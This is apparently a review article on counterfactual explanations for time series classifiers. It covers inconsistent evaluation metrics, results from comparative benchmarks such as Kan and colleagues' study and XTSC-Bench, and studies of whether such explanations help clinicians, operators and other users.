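| Log-likelihood | How probable the series is under a model of the data distribution | It can be unreliable if there are too few series to train the model |
| DTW distance | How far the series is from its nearest neighbours in the target class, after alignment | It can miss an event that happens at the wrong time |
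| Neighbour labels | What share of the nearest training series belong to the target class | It ignores how far away those neighbours are |
| Latent distance | How far the classifier's internal representation is from those of training series | It can miss anything the classifier ignores |

The isolation forest's weakness comes from splitting on one value at a time. Suppose half of the training series have a peak at step 30 and the other half at step 100. A counterfactual with both peaks contains no value that is unusual for its time step. To isolate it, a tree would have to split on both steps, which is unlikely when it picks each step at random from 150.

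A score based on neighbours' labels can miss even more obvious flaws. If the last value of x′ were 100 instead of 0.005, and all the training series ended at 0, the extra distance would be the same for every training series. The nearest neighbours and the score would therefore stay the same, even though the counterfactual would now end with an implausible jump.

Researchers normally train outlier detectors on all the classes together, as Li and colleagues did in their experiments. A detector trained this way can show that a counterfactual resembles some real series, but not that it resembles the target class, so the unchanged query would usually pass. Measuring the DTW distance to target-class neighbours avoids this problem, but the result depends on the number of neighbours. Kostrzewa and colleagues average over the nearest ten. The Cricket dataset has an average of only 15 recordings per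 class, even before any are set aside for testing, so ten neighbours include most of the class. A counterfactual that perfectly matches one unusual recording would score badly if the other neighbours look different.

*CEL* (2026), a library and benchmark for counterfactual methods in general, measures plausibility by log-likelihood under a masked autoregressive flow, a neural network that learns to estimate the probability density of the data. Higher values mean that the counterfactual is estimated to be more typical of the data. Kostrzewa and colleagues also want to try such models because they could represent several distinct shapes within one class.

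Kan and colleagues doubt both distances between raw series, which may not reflect how the data are really distributed, and autoencoders, which need delicate tuning on small datasets. They use the classifier itself. They take the output of its last internal layer, r, as a compact representation of the counterfactual, and calculate the average squared distance to the five nearest training representations:

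D(r) = (1/5) · Σ (r − rⱼ)²

The score is D(r), the counterfactual's average squared distance from its neighbours, divided by the average D of the training series. For example, if the counterfactual's D is 6 and the training average is 2, the score is 3. One version of the score uses all the training series, and another uses only those that the classifier assigns to the target class.

Kan and colleagues found similar patterns with the two versions in their experiments, and they recommend the first if a researcher reports only one. The second seems better suited to counterfactuals, because a series that still looks like its original class can score well on the first.

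The latent distance is partly circular because it uses the classifier being explained to judge whether the explanation is realistic. If a burst of noise doesn't affect the network, its internal representation may not contain the noise, and the score stays low. The measure does detect some unrealistic edits, such as the zigzag on the falling edge of a GunPoint curve in the Wachter counterfactual, which had a large latent distance. But each network has its own representation, so a higher score for one classifier than for another does not mean that its counterfactuals are less realistic. The measure also requires access to the network's internal layers.

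Applying any of these measures to real series outside the training data is a sensible check. If a detector flags 40% of those series, flagging 45% of the counterfactuals is only weak evidence against the method that generated them.

### Diversity, run time and consistency

Huang and colleagues define diversity as the variety among several counterfactuals for one query. It can be calculated from the distances between them. But Delaney and colleagues warn that counterfactuals can be far apart and still violate the rules of the domain, so high diversity is only useful if each counterfactual is plausible.

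Run time is simple to measure, but it is easy to make unfair comparisons. Kan and colleagues report the average time per counterfactual and exclude SETS's shapelet search, because it runs once per dataset and has an adjustable time limit. Li and colleagues report training time, generation time and the total, which lets users estimate the time needed for their own number of queries.

Consistency is the share of counterfactuals that remain valid for a different classifier. Kan and colleagues trained a second fully convolutional network from different random starting weights and tested both networks on queries that they classified correctly. On GunPoint, 82% of Native Guide's counterfactuals worked for both networks. For SETS, the figure was 72% of all queries but 88% of those for which it found a valid counterfactual, so which method looks more consistent depends on the denominator.

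Kan and colleagues argue that consistent counterfactuals generalise better, which is useful for learning how the classes differ. But when the aim is to find faults in one network, a low consistency score can be a good sign, because a counterfactual that exposes a quirk of that network should not work on another.

### Averages that include failures

A method that returns the query unchanged scores perfectly on proximity and sparsity, and its output is as plausible as the original recording. Only the validity score would show that the predicted class did not change. Averaging the other three scores over all attempts can therefore make a method look better when it fails more often.

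A method can score well on proximity and plausibility because its edits are too small to change the predicted class. In the GunPoint results of Kostrzewa and colleagues, Glacier has an average L1 distance of 0.639, compared with 4.478 for their own method, and the isolation forest accepts all of Glacier's series. But none of Glacier's series changed class, while 97.5% of the other method's did. *M-CELS* similarly reports that the competitor with the lowest L1 distance in its experiments had a low target probability.

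Refoyo and Luengo argue that the other measures lose their significance when a counterfactual is invalid, and calculate them only for valid ones. Multi-SpaCE applies the same principle during its search by subtracting 100 from every objective of an invalid candidate, so that any valid candidate dominates it.

Leaving out the failures can also make average distances misleading, because the remaining queries may be the easier ones. Suppose method A solves only four easy queries, each with a distance of 1. Method B solves the same four with a distance of 0.8 and six harder ones with a distance of 3. B is better on every query that both solved, but its average is 2.12 and A's is 1. Something similar may have happened on the ECG200 heartbeats, where Glacier had an average distance of 0.42 and Multi-SpaCE 2.56. Glacier's average covers only the 17% of queries that it solved, while Multi-SpaCE's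 covers all of them. Refoyo and Luengo point out Glacier's low validity.

A fair comparison would use only the queries that every method solved and report validity rates alongside the results. If one method solves very few queries, a researcher could instead assign each failure the distance to the nearest unlike neighbour, since a user could always use that series as the counterfactual. Stating which counterfactuals an average includes also helps. Li and colleagues do this for their test of the policy without stored attempts, but not for the main comparison, in which Glacier's validity falls to zero on some datasets.

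### Scoring a method on what it optimises

A method usually scores well on a measure it was built to minimise. The Wachter objective includes the L1 distance, so Delaney and colleagues find its low L1 distances unsurprising. The soft-DTW method moves its counterfactuals towards the same neighbours that its DTW score uses. These scores show that the optimisation works, but not that the measure reflects what a reader needs.

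The advantage can also be less direct. In tests by Kan and colleagues, the unaltered nearest unlike neighbour ranked first on latent distance for univariate data. They expected this, because the neighbour is a real series. But the neighbour is also one of the training series that the measure searches, so unless the code excludes it, one of its five distances is zero.

Refoyo and Luengo's results on the Coffee dataset show how much a method's plausibility ranking can depend on the measure. They scale each outlier score to the range found in the training data, so values near 0 are typical and values above 1 are more extreme than any training series. The version of Glacier that searches a latent space was by far the most plausible of six methods on the autoencoder score, with 0.32 against 0.96 or more for the rest. It was the least plausible on the isolation forest score, with 1.32 against 0.44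 or less, and on the local outlier factor, with 27.42 against 3.99 or less.

The likely reason is that this version of Glacier produces its series with a decoder, and an autoencoder can easily rebuild a decoder's output. Glacier's counterfactuals were also more than four times as far from the query as those of any other method, which fits the two unfavourable scores better than the autoencoder score. An evaluation that used only the autoencoder would have ranked the strangest series as the most realistic, although this is an extreme case based on about 13 valid counterfactuals.

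Refoyo and Luengo have the same problem with their own method, Multi-SpaCE, because it uses an autoencoder's error as one of its objectives. They add two detectors that the search doesn't use, so readers can check whether the result depends on the autoencoder.

### One name for different quantities

The definitions of "sparsity" and "confidence" vary between papers, as does whether a higher or lower score is better. The table shows the scores x′ would get under different papers' definitions.

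| Name and source | Quantity | Score for x′ | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity, Refoyo and Luengo | Share of values changed | 0.30 | Lower |
| Sparsity, *M-CELS* | Share of values unchanged | 0.70 | Higher |
| Sparsity, Huang and colleagues | Number of values changed | 3 | Lower |
| Sparsity, Kostrzewa and colleagues | L1 distance | 3.005 | Lower |
| Confidence, CONFETTI experiments | 1 minus the probability of the original class | 0.56 | Higher |
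| Confidence, Jutte and colleagues | Probability of the class predicted for x′ | 0.45 | Higher |
| Precision, Lang and colleagues | L2 distance between the predicted probabilities and the target | 0.71 | Lower |

Depending on the definition used, a sparsity of 0.9 can mean that a method changed 10% of the series or 90% of it. The formula printed in *M-CELS* counts the changed values in all channels but divides only by the number of time steps, so changing every value of a six-channel series would give a sparsity of −5. The code presumably divides by the total number of values, since the paper describes the score as a percentage.

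Plausibility is also reported in opposite ways. If an isolation forest flags two of 100 counterfactuals as outliers, Delaney and colleagues would report 0.02, the share of outliers, while Kostrzewa and colleagues would report 0.98, the share of normal series. Li and colleagues report outlier scores instead of a share.

Schlegel and Seidl designed their software library, CFTS, partly to standardise evaluation. Shared code helps, but researchers still have to choose which quantity to report, as the mixed units in the ConceptCF comparison show.

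## Which methods do best when tested under the same conditions?

Papers that introduce a method use their own datasets, classifier and measures, so readers can rarely compare scores across papers directly. Kan and colleagues ran six methods on the same data with the same classifiers, and no method did best on every measure.

Kan and colleagues compared six methods: the unaltered nearest unlike neighbour, Native Guide, CoMTE, SETS, the Wachter objective and TSEvo. They chose methods that had available code and could explain PyTorch networks. They used 10 multivariate datasets and 20 univariate ones, which ranged from pedestrian counts with 24 time steps to hand outlines with 2,709. Native Guide ran only on the univariate data and CoMTE only on the multivariate data. The classifiers were a fully convolutional network, a multilayer perceptron and InceptionTime.

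Every method targeted the class with the second-highest probability and stopped once that class's probability reached 0.5. The Wachter objective and TSEvo usually needed several minutes per counterfactual, so on larger datasets they were tested on only 160 randomly chosen queries, with the classes in their original proportions. The number 160 came from running Native Guide on 10, 20, 40 and more queries and finding that its averages settled at 160. A method timed out on a dataset if it took more than an hour on each of ten queries in a row.

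### Results on univariate series

The table shows which methods ranked high and low on the univariate data. "Neighbour" is the unaltered nearest unlike neighbour. Native Guide has no results for the multilayer perceptron, so its rankings cover only the other two classifiers.

| Measure | High ranks | Low ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Neighbour, Native Guide, TSEvo | Wachter, SETS |
| L1 and L2 distance | Wachter, then Native Guide | Neighbour, SETS |
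| Maximum distance | Native Guide | SETS |
| Share of values visibly changed | Wachter, TSEvo | SETS |
| Sensitivity to invisible changes | Neighbour, SETS | Wachter, TSEvo |
| Number of changed segments | Native Guide, neighbour | Wachter, TSEvo |
| Plausibility | Neighbour, then Native Guide | TSEvo |
| Time per counterfactual | Neighbour, Native Guide | Wachter, TSEvo |

The Wachter objective's rank on L1 and the neighbour's rank on plausibility are unsurprising. Native Guide's second place on L1 and L2 is more surprising, because it doesn't optimise any distance. TSEvo's poor plausibility with all three classifiers is also surprising, because its window mutations copy real data. Kan and colleagues suspect that these random replacements put segments in the wrong order.

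Results from the consistency test by Kan and colleagues show how often each method fails on four two-class datasets, which ranks do not. The test measures the share of counterfactuals that also work for a second network, both among all queries and among the valid counterfactuals. Dividing the first share by the second gives the validity for the first network. In each cell below, the first number is this validity and the second is the percentage of queries whose counterfactual worked for both networks.

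| Dataset | Native Guide | TSEvo | SETS | Wachter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint | 100 / 82 | 100 / 58 | 82 / 72 | 97 / 54 |
| PowerCons | 100 / 57 | 100 / 24 | 38 / 26 | 82 / 6 |
| Strawberry | 100 / 71 | 100 / 47 | 84 / 54 | 96 / 30 |
| Wafer | 100 / 87 | 100 / 80 | 55 / 55 | 64 / 44 |

The Wachter objective failed on more than a third of the Wafer queries. It usually succeeded on PowerCons, but hardly any of its counterfactuals there worked for the second network, so most seem to depend on quirks of the first network.

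The Wachter search fails when it reaches its limit of 500 iterations, which happened on almost every dataset even though Kan and colleagues had raised λ from its default of 0.1 to 10. SETS can fail because it has no shapelets to insert. On the Computers dataset, it discarded the shapelets that occurred in more than one class, which left some classes with none.

One query from Chinatown, the dataset of pedestrian counts on weekdays and weekends, shows what these differences look like in practice.

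- Native Guide replaced the counts from midnight to 4 a.m., which reflects the busier nights at weekends.
- SETS replaced the hours from 1 to 10 a.m. with a falling curve, which conveys much the same thing.
- TSEvo also changed the hours around midnight, but it altered the counts from noon until late at night as well.
- The Wachter objective added a sudden jump at 7 p.m. that no training day contains. It still scored well on L1, L2 and sparsity.

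SETS did well here because every series starts at the same hour. On GunPoint, SETS inserted a dip but rescaled it badly, leaving a gap near step 135 unlike anything in the training data.

### Multivariate series and time-outs

On the multivariate data, the neighbour, CoMTE and TSEvo always produced valid counterfactuals. The neighbour was again the most plausible, followed by CoMTE, while SETS and TSEvo did poorly.

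SETS ranked first on L1 and L2, although it had been among the worst on univariate data. Kan and colleagues doubt that the first-place ranking reflects a real strength. SETS divides its shapelet search time equally among the channels, so it may find few good shapelets in each, which would limit it to small changes. On some datasets it produced only a few valid counterfactuals.

The table shows how many seconds each method took on average to generate a counterfactual for the fully convolutional network, on six of the 13 multivariate datasets that Kan and colleagues started with.

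| Dataset (channels × steps) | CoMTE | SETS | TSEvo | Wachter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libras (2 × 45) | 5 | 0.4 | 98 | 4 |
| BasicMotions (6 × 100) | 8 | 0.7 | 121 | 73 |
| UWaveGestureLibrary (3 × 315) | 5 | 3 | 118 | 1,171 |
| NATOPS (24 × 51) | 9 | Time-out | 147 | 595 |
| Heartbeat (61 × 405) | 23 | Time-out | 1,009 | Time-out |
| EigenWorms (6 × 17,894) | 69 | 128 | Time-out | Time-out |

SETS has trouble with many channels because it tries combinations of them when changing a single channel isn't enough. TSEvo is slow even on short series, but its running time grows more gradually than the Wachter search's as the input gets larger. The Wachter search took 300 times as long on UWaveGestureLibrary as on Libras, although the UWaveGestureLibrary series have only about ten times as many values.

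The Wachter results may be partly due to the code. Kan and colleagues took it from Delaney and colleagues, who had minimised the objective with Nelder–Mead, a gradient-free search that works poorly with many variables. If the benchmark used the same search, its time-outs and abrupt changes are weaker evidence about the objective itself. Li and colleagues later ran a gradient-based version on 13 datasets, including HandOutlines, on which the benchmark's version had timed out with two classifiers.

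### How much depends on the classifier?

The methods ranked similarly across the three classifiers on L1, L2, sparsity and time, but not on validity, maximum distance or plausibility. The Wachter objective ranked just below Native Guide on plausibility with the fully convolutional network, but did worse with the other two classifiers. SETS did poorly with the fully convolutional network and relatively well with the others.

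The plausibility ranks may vary partly because that measure, unlike the maximum distance, depends on the classifier's internal representation. With the multilayer perceptron, the unaltered neighbour ranked first on maximum distance, so the other methods' largest change to any single value tended to exceed the largest change from replacing the whole series with the neighbour.

The benchmark supports limited recommendations. Kan and colleagues suggest Native Guide for univariate series when the network's weights are accessible, and CoMTE for multivariate series. They recommend the Wachter objective and TSEvo for short series when the aim is to locate the decision boundary, which can expose irrelevant features the classifier has learned.

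This comparison can't show whether newer methods are better, because it included none from 2025 or 2026. It also included no methods that search a latent space or learn a saliency map. The multivariate rankings leave out the Heartbeat, NATOPS and EigenWorms datasets, because some methods timed out on them, and the Wachter objective, because it timed out too often. The rankings therefore provide little evidence about series with dozens of channels or very many time steps, where speed matters most. Li and colleagues cite a more recent comparison for univariate series, *Counterfactual explanation bake-off* (2026), as a source for their evaluation measures.

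### XTSC-Bench: counterfactuals beside saliency maps

In *XTSC-Bench*, Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023) compared two counterfactual methods, TSEvo and Native Guide, with nine saliency methods on 60 univariate and 60 multivariate synthetic datasets with 50 time steps each. To create two classes, they added a constant to a chosen region of some series and subtracted it from the same region of others, so they knew which values determined the class. They trained a convolutional and a recurrent network on each dataset and kept only the networks with an accuracy above 90%.

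They scored the explanations on four properties:

- Complexity is the entropy of the weights, which is low if a few values have most of the weight.
- Reliability is the extent to which the weights fall inside the decisive region.
- Faithfulness is how well the weights match the change in the classifier's output when uninformative values replace parts of the series.
- Robustness is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

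A counterfactual has no weights, so the size of the change at each step presumably takes their place.

TSEvo and Native Guide produced more complex explanations than the saliency methods. On univariate data, they were also more sensitive to small input changes than the saliency methods that perturb the input. Most methods were similarly faithful, and all were less reliable on multivariate data. None of the more elaborate methods was consistently better than the plain saliency methods.

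The complexity result is weak evidence against counterfactuals. Changing a single step scores 0, while changing 15 neighbouring steps by equal amounts scores ln 15, or about 2.7. Lower scores are better, so if the decisive region is 15 steps long, an isolated spike scores better than a change that covers the region. Reliability has a similar bias, because a counterfactual may need to change only part of the region to flip the class. The robustness result is more worrying. Slight noise can change which nearest neighbour Native Guide uses, and TSEvo's random mutations can produce a different result even for the same input. Two patients with nearly identical heartbeats could therefore receive quite different explanations.

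### The software behind the comparisons

Höllig and colleagues built XTSC-Bench on TSInterpret, a Python package that gives explanation methods for time series a common interface. Kan and colleagues used the same package for every method except the Wachter objective. This makes their results easier to reproduce, but any error in TSInterpret's version of TSEvo or Native Guide would affect both studies, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

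CFTS, the library by Schlegel and Seidl, covers many more methods (23), including Glacier, M-CELS and Multi-SpaCE, but none based on reinforcement learning. It also measures some properties that Kan and colleagues did not, such as whether a counterfactual preserves the original series' frequencies and the relationship between each value and earlier ones. tscf-eval's *Counterfactuals Module* likewise provides one interface for published methods.

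Schlegel and Seidl have not yet used CFTS for a scored benchmark. Their paper rates whole families of methods from low to high, based on published results and their own judgement, and some of these ratings conflict with the benchmark:

| Family and property | Schlegel and Seidl's rating | Result in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation-based, validity | High | Wachter often failed |
| Optimisation-based, computing cost | Low | Wachter timed out on 6 of 13 multivariate datasets |
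| Evolutionary, temporal coherence | High | TSEvo changed many separate segments |
| Evolutionary, realism | Medium to high | TSEvo had low plausibility with every classifier |

Each rating covers a whole family, but the benchmark tested one method from each. Sub-SpaCE and Multi-SpaCE, which keep their edits in a few segments, probably raise the rating for evolutionary methods. The low compute requirement assumes a gradient search, which the benchmark may not have used.

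A common interface also does not guarantee that the code matches the published method. If the CFTS version of AB-CF uses attention weights, as Schlegel and Seidl write, its scores are for a different algorithm from the published one.

### Why do papers disagree about the same method?

TSEvo and CoMTE always found valid counterfactuals in the benchmark. But *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* reports validity of only 80% for TSEvo and 93% for CoMTE with the same type of network. Its experiments capped TSEvo's iterations and limited CoMTE to one distractor and 100 iterations, which may explain the difference.

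The results for Glacier vary much more:

| Experiments | Datasets | Glacier's validity |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (the original paper) | 40 | Similar to the best of three competitors |
| Jutte and colleagues | 5 | 100% on each |
| Płudowski and colleagues | 6 | About 41% to 44% on average |
| Kostrzewa and colleagues | 6 | 0% to 46%, with an average of 18% |
| Li and colleagues | 13 | High on some, 0% on others |

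The choice of datasets cannot fully explain the differences in results, because GunPoint alone has results of both 0% and 100%. In the experiments by Kostrzewa and colleagues, Glacier averaged 14% on five of the six datasets that Płudowski and colleagues used. To average 41% across all six, it would need at least 29% on those five, even if it had solved every query on the sixth, Wine.

**Target class.** Those five datasets have only two classes, so the target could only be the other class. Both papers also count any change of class as valid. Extremum describes Glacier as particularly suited to two-class problems. But in the tests by Kostrzewa and colleagues, Glacier reached 36% on CBF, which has three classes, and did worse on four of the five two-class datasets.

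Płudowski and colleagues searched an autoencoder's latent space because earlier work had found that this gave the highest validity. This may have helped, but searching a latent space does not guarantee high validity, since the Glacier version that fell to 0% validity on some datasets in Li and colleagues' tests also searched one.

The Wachter procedure raises λ, the weight on the target prediction, until the class flips. Glacier, as implemented in tscf_eval, keeps the balance between target probability and distance fixed, so its search can settle or run out of steps before the class changes. A strong distance penalty is unlikely to be the only reason Glacier flipped none of the GunPoint queries, because it changed the series more than M-CELS, which flipped 42.5% of them. Kostrzewa and colleagues report an average L1 distance of 0.639 for Glacier and 0.129 for M-CELS. Glacier's changes seem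 to have been in the wrong places, and if this run searched a latent space, some of them may have been reconstruction error.

Płudowski and colleagues explained the predictions of InceptionTime, while Kostrzewa and colleagues explained those of a small convolutional network. Both classifiers were 100% accurate on GunPoint, but equally accurate networks can differ in how sharply their probabilities change near the series being explained. In the benchmark by Kan and colleagues, the same Wachter code reached its iteration limit less often with the two convolutional classifiers than with the multilayer perceptron. The code may also differ between studies, since Jutte and colleagues took most of their implementations from CFTS, while Kostrzewa and colleagues point to the original Glacier repository.

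None of these experiments varied one factor at a time. Running the original code and the CFTS version on the same trained GunPoint network would show how much of the gap comes from the implementation. Repeating the run with more steps and a lower weight on distance would show whether the settings caused the 0% result.

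## Do high-scoring counterfactuals help people?

A computer can calculate every score in the benchmarks without anyone looking at a counterfactual. Whether a high-scoring counterfactual is a useful explanation depends on what someone wants to use it for. They may want to understand what a classifier responds to, find out whether the classifier has learned something wrong, or decide what to do about its prediction.

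| Purpose | What the counterfactual needs | A direct test with people |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the classifier | Validity, and few changes, all of them visible | Can they predict its output for new series? |
| Finding its faults | Validity, and a change small enough to isolate one feature | Do they find a fault that someone planted? |
| Deciding what to do | A change that a person can bring about, including its later effects | Do their decisions or results improve? |

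Tests of whether counterfactuals help people are rare. *ECG-XPLAIM*, a paper on detecting irregular heartbeats, cites a review of explainable AI in cardiology in which only 11% of the studies involved clinicians and 43% did not assess the quality of the explanations. The few studies that showed time series counterfactuals to people mostly asked for their opinions.

### What people liked

To test GenFacts with people, Seifi and colleagues made extra radar recordings of deliberately ambiguous diagonal swipes, such as an up-right movement by a user who meant to swipe right. Five evaluators then judged counterfactuals from six methods, including CFProto, which guides its search with a typical example of the target class. A counterfactual counted as interpretable if it clearly corrected the movement and showed how to adjust it towards the intended gesture. The table lists these judgements beside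 the computed scores.

| Method | Distance from query | Plausibility | Judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenFacts | 97.5 | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| CoMTE | 63.4 | 68.8% | 38.6% |
| SPARCE | 450.6 | 0% | 9.7% |
| Multi-SpaCE | 28.8 | 71.9% | 5.5% |
| TSEvo | 50.6 | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| CFProto | 1.8 | 0% | 2.1% |

Seifi and colleagues conclude that a small distance does not make a counterfactual understandable, and CFProto's results support this. Their plausibility score does not reliably indicate whether people will understand a counterfactual either. Multi-SpaCE ranked second on plausibility, yet the evaluators found almost none of its counterfactuals interpretable. The mismatch may partly come from the data, since the researchers computed the scores on the radar dataset and collected the judgements on the diagonal swipes.

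The study collected opinions from only five people, and the paper does not say whether they knew which method had produced each counterfactual. Because the data were gestures, a stronger test would have been to show users the corrected movement, let them swipe again, and use the classifier's response to see whether the explanation had helped.

*UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) tested counterfactual explanations of electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, with seven heart specialists. The method extends CoMTE so that it can replace stretches of time within a channel. The specialists saw abnormal ECGs with a "normal" counterfactual drawn underneath, and rated how far it made the diagnostic criteria for the abnormality more apparent. The average rating was 3.69 out of 5, where 4 meant "helpful". Ratings were highest for right bundle branch block, a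 delay in the heart's electrical conduction (4.04), and lowest for sinus bradycardia, a slow heartbeat (3.11).

These ratings are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the clinicians understood the classifier. A counterfactual that illustrates the textbook difference between two conditions would score well on this question even if the network relied on something else. The classifier had also labelled every ECG in the questionnaire correctly, so the clinicians' ability to notice a mistake was not tested. One of the clinicians thanked in the paper for taking part is also a co-author.

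*From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) reports interviews with three practitioners who had between three and more than 40 years of experience reading ECGs. All three preferred seeing one counterfactual, with the important regions highlighted, to seeing several at once. They were concerned when a counterfactual for a heart attack changed chest leads that did not match the known location of the damage. But they also said that some unexpected regions contained subtle features they might have overlooked. One of them wanted the amount of detail to depend on the setting, with a short reason in an emergency department and richer alternatives in a specialist clinic.

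*Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) tested a dashboard with five operators at a pulp mill. The model was a forecaster, and the counterfactuals were five similar past situations in which the pulp had stayed within the desired range. This suited the operators, who already searched old records for situations like the present one. They preferred seeing counterfactuals and feature importance together to seeing either alone, but had trouble judging how similar the past situations were to the current one. Again, the study measured preference, not whether the operators ran the process better.

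### Can people predict the classifier?

In a stricter test, called forward simulation, people predict the classifier's output for new series. Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues used it in *XAI for Time Series Classification* to evaluate a tool developed at the University of Bergen. The tool shows prototypes, which are typical real series of each class, and counterfactuals made with Native Guide. Users can also drag individual points of a curve and see how this changes the predicted class, the classifier's confidence and the counterfactual.

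The 65 volunteers were informatics students and researchers, split at random into three groups. One group trained with prototypes alone, one with prototypes and counterfactuals, and one with both plus the interactive editing. Each participant then guessed the classifier's label for ten real series from each of up to three datasets. Two of these, ItalyPowerDemand and Chinatown, come from the UCR archive. In the third, each series shows a day's power use at a charging station for electric cars, and the classifier labels the day as weekday or weekend. The table shows the share of correct guesses. Random guessing would give about 50%.

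| Training | ItalyPowerDemand | Chinatown | Car charging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 65.9% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| Prototypes and counterfactuals | 61.9% | 81.3% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| Both, with editing | 60.2% | 76.2% | 55.7% | 64.0% |

Counterfactuals did not help, and the group without them did slightly better. Håvardstun and colleagues suggest that non-experts may not be able to use the extra information. They also suggest that people who experiment with the curves may find exceptions to a rough rule and abandon it, even though it would have worked for most of the test series. The groups spent about the same time in total, roughly 15 minutes, so those with more to study may have studied it less carefully.

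This is weak evidence that counterfactuals do harm. Each of the first two groups had only 16 or 17 people per dataset, and individual scores varied a lot. Most of the gap between these groups comes from the car-charging data, where the classifier was right only 57% of the time, although always choosing the larger class would have been right about 74% of the time. On the other two datasets, the average gap is about one percentage point. The test may also have favoured prototypes because it used ordinary real series, and a counterfactual is most useful for borderline cases, since it shows where one class turns into the other.

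Better explanation scores don't always lead to better predictions either. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 people, using heatmaps instead of counterfactuals. They hid a peak or a valley in a randomly wandering curve, and this feature determined which of two classes a simulated AI chose. Participants had to work out the rule from the heatmaps and from feedback during training. When the heatmap covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the decisive region, participants predicted the class correctly 69%, 62%, 54% and 52% of the time, respectively. The difference between the two best heatmaps was inconclusive, and the two worst did not differ meaningfully. Even with a perfect heatmap, many participants stayed close to chance.

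In the heatmap experiment's exploratory results, people's ratings of the explanations were related to their prediction accuracy only when the heatmap was fully correct, and some people who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. If the same holds for counterfactuals, the ratings of GenFacts and UniCoMTE cannot replace a test of understanding. A similar experiment with counterfactuals would be easy to run. The heatmap showed only where to look, whereas a counterfactual that turned the peak into a valley would also show what distinguishes the classes.

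Forward simulation has a different problem with experts, who can score well by knowing the process being modelled, without having learned anything about the model. In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hid a model's forecast from control-room operators in mining and pulp production and asked them to predict it from feature-importance displays. Only four of the 13 operators counted in this result relied on the explanations. The others read the sensors they normally use and predicted where the process was heading.

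### A heartbeat that nobody can edit

Chukwu and colleagues argue that current counterfactual methods are fundamentally insufficient for clinical recommendations. They distinguish between an explanation, which describes a different input, and a recommendation, which proposes an action. The usual methods search for the closest series with a different label. A recommendation should instead search among the actions a that are open to the person:

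minimise cost(a) so that f(x′(a)) ≠ f(x)

Here x′(a) is the series that would result from the action. Computing it requires a causal model, or at least rules about what can change.

Chukwu and colleagues give the example of an app for people with type 2 diabetes. Suppose a classifier flags any day with a blood glucose reading above 10, and the readings are 6, 11, 10 and 8. Lowering the second reading to 9.9 removes the flag at an L1 distance of 1.1, but nobody can lower one reading without affecting the later ones. If eating less carbohydrate lowered the last three readings by 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the series would be 6, 9, 8.5 and 7.5, at a distance of 4. The first counterfactual therefore scores better on proximity, although no change of diet would produce it. Chukwu and colleagues propose changing one time point, modelling its effect on the rest of the series, and only then running the classifier.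 They call the failure to do this a temporal blind spot.

They also want researchers to start from who the user is, what that person can change, and in what setting. Advice should also work when people follow it imperfectly, but their noise tests on ECG200 suggest that many counterfactuals would not. The noise affected the two target classes differently, so some people would get less dependable advice than others. However, these tests involved no patients or clinicians. Since patients cannot carry out a change to an ECG, the noise here can represent only measurement error.

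A counterfactual can score well on validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility and still be useless as advice. Suppose a classifier labels a patient's ECG abnormal, and the counterfactual lowers one wave to change the label to normal. The patient cannot lower the wave. As Chukwu and colleagues note, people can change their physical activity but not their ECG. Even a drug that produced the counterfactual trace might leave the disease untreated.

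A counterfactual can still work as an explanation. *Signal or noise?*, an evaluation of heatmaps for ECG classifiers, points out that highlighting the T-wave, which marks the heart's electrical recovery, could refer to its height, its shape or an interval that ends with it. A counterfactual that only lowers the wave shows that the change in height was enough to change the label. A cardiologist can then judge whether that is a sensible reason.

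The same applies to machines. Meng (2024), in *Advancing Explainability in Multivariate Time Series Classification through Generative Models*, shows a counterfactual in which the classifier would have predicted no failure if past vibration had been lower. Nobody can change past vibration, and it is only a symptom. But an expert can sometimes work out an action from the symptom. In an industrial example from *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), one signal had gone flat and no longer moved with a related one. The counterfactual changed only the flat signal. An engineer could conclude from this that the sensor was broken and needed fixing, although the counterfactual did not include that repair.

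A counterfactual used as a recommendation should therefore describe a feasible intervention, but explanations in general don't have to. Chukwu and colleagues sometimes require feasibility for all time series counterfactuals, though they also accept that debugging a model and advising a patient call for different methods.

### Implausible but informative

A counterfactual can help developers find faults in a model even if it is implausible. Suppose a network detects abnormal heartbeats by a hum from the recording equipment. If removing only the hum changes the label, the network's decision on that recording depended on the hum. This is true even if the edited trace doesn't look like a real heartbeat and nobody could act on it. The change does have to be small, because a counterfactual far from the decision boundary would probably alter the heartbeat as well, and the developer could not tell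 which change mattered.

The UniCoMTE study contains two real examples of counterfactuals that were poor medical illustrations but useful clues about the data. In most of their ratings, clinicians judged the first misleading because it had flat or distorted stretches. The method copies its segments from training recordings labelled normal, so this counterfactual also showed the developers that some of those recordings were faulty, even though they had already filtered out 821 nearly flat ones. The second was meant to correct a slow heartbeat, but the original and counterfactual traces both ran at about 50 beats per minute. Li and colleagues attribute failures like this largely to inconsistent labels.

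An odd change in a counterfactual suggests, but does not prove, that the classifier relies on that change. In *ExECG* (2026), a software framework for explaining ECG models, a counterfactual raised the model's predicted probability of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from 0.0005 to 0.7712. It also added variation between peaks that the condition does not directly explain. To find out whether the new label depends on that variation, one would have to restore the original values there and run the classifier again.

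A developer also needs to know whether the fault affects other recordings, because networks can react erratically to inputs that never occur. Li and colleagues checked this by applying the changes that corrected one misclassified ECG to others with the same error. The changes corrected 43% to 58% of these, depending on the condition, although the lowest figure comes from only eight recordings.

### What nobody has measured yet

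No participant in these studies had to look for a flaw. A direct test would be to train a classifier on data with a planted flaw, such as the hum, and give developers either plausible counterfactuals or the nearest ones. If the argument above is right, developers given the nearest counterfactuals should find the flaw more often, even if they like those explanations less.

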